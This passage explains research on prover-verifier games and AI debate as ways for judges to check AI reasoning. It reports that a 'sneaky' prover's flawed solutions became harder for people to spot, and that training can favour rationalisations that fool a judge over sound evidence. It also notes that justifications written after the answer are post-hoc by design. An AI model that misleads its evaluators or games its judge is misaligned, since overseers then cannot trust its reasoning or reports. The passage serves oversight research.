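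The researchers also gave people 45 seconds to check each solution. When the prover was trained only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and people judged them less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds. By the end, they were as easy to check as solutions from before training. The helpful prover was also considerably more accurate than before training, though less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers. People found it harder to spot the flaws in the sneaky prover's later solutions, but the researchers warn that this result came from a pilot study with design problems.

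The method needs a correct answer for every training problem, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover. Such answers do not exist in the many areas where evidence-only judges would be most useful. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to others, but they did not test this, and they trained on only one set of fairly easy problems.

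### Which errors remain

Training eventually favours rationalisation if any available rationalisation passes the judge more often than sound evidence does. In the worked example, the judge accepted the device 100% of the time and sound evidence 90%. If a critic lowered these rates to 80% and 85%, training would eventually favour sound evidence, even though the judge would reject more of it than before. If the critic lowered them to 60% and 50%, the judge would accept far fewer rationalisations, but training would still favour the device.

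| Change to the judge | Errors it reduces | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it the source | Accepting claims that the source contradicts | Accepting errors that need more than the source to detect |
| Has it reason first | Giving high scores to responses that please only a hasty judge | Accepting exploits that also fool the judge it learned from |
| Adds a trained critic | Accepting flaws that the critic can demonstrate | Rejecting sound work because of a bluff |
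| Retrains it on a misleading prover's solutions | Accepting the kinds of wrong solution that the prover found | Accepting kinds that the prover never tried |

Debate and prover-verifier training both measure a judge's errors against the correctness of the final answer. DeepMind's judge had to decide whether the answer was right, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. A critic that found a false step still had to persuade the judge that the answer was wrong, and a correct answer with faulty reasoning counted as a win for the solver. Kirchner and colleagues also labelled solutions by their answers, and they distinguish a legible solution from an account of how the prover reasoned.

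So neither method discourages a model from choosing a correct answer first and writing its reasons afterwards. Kirchner and colleagues even propose avoiding the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and a second model then write the justification, which would make the justification post-hoc by design.
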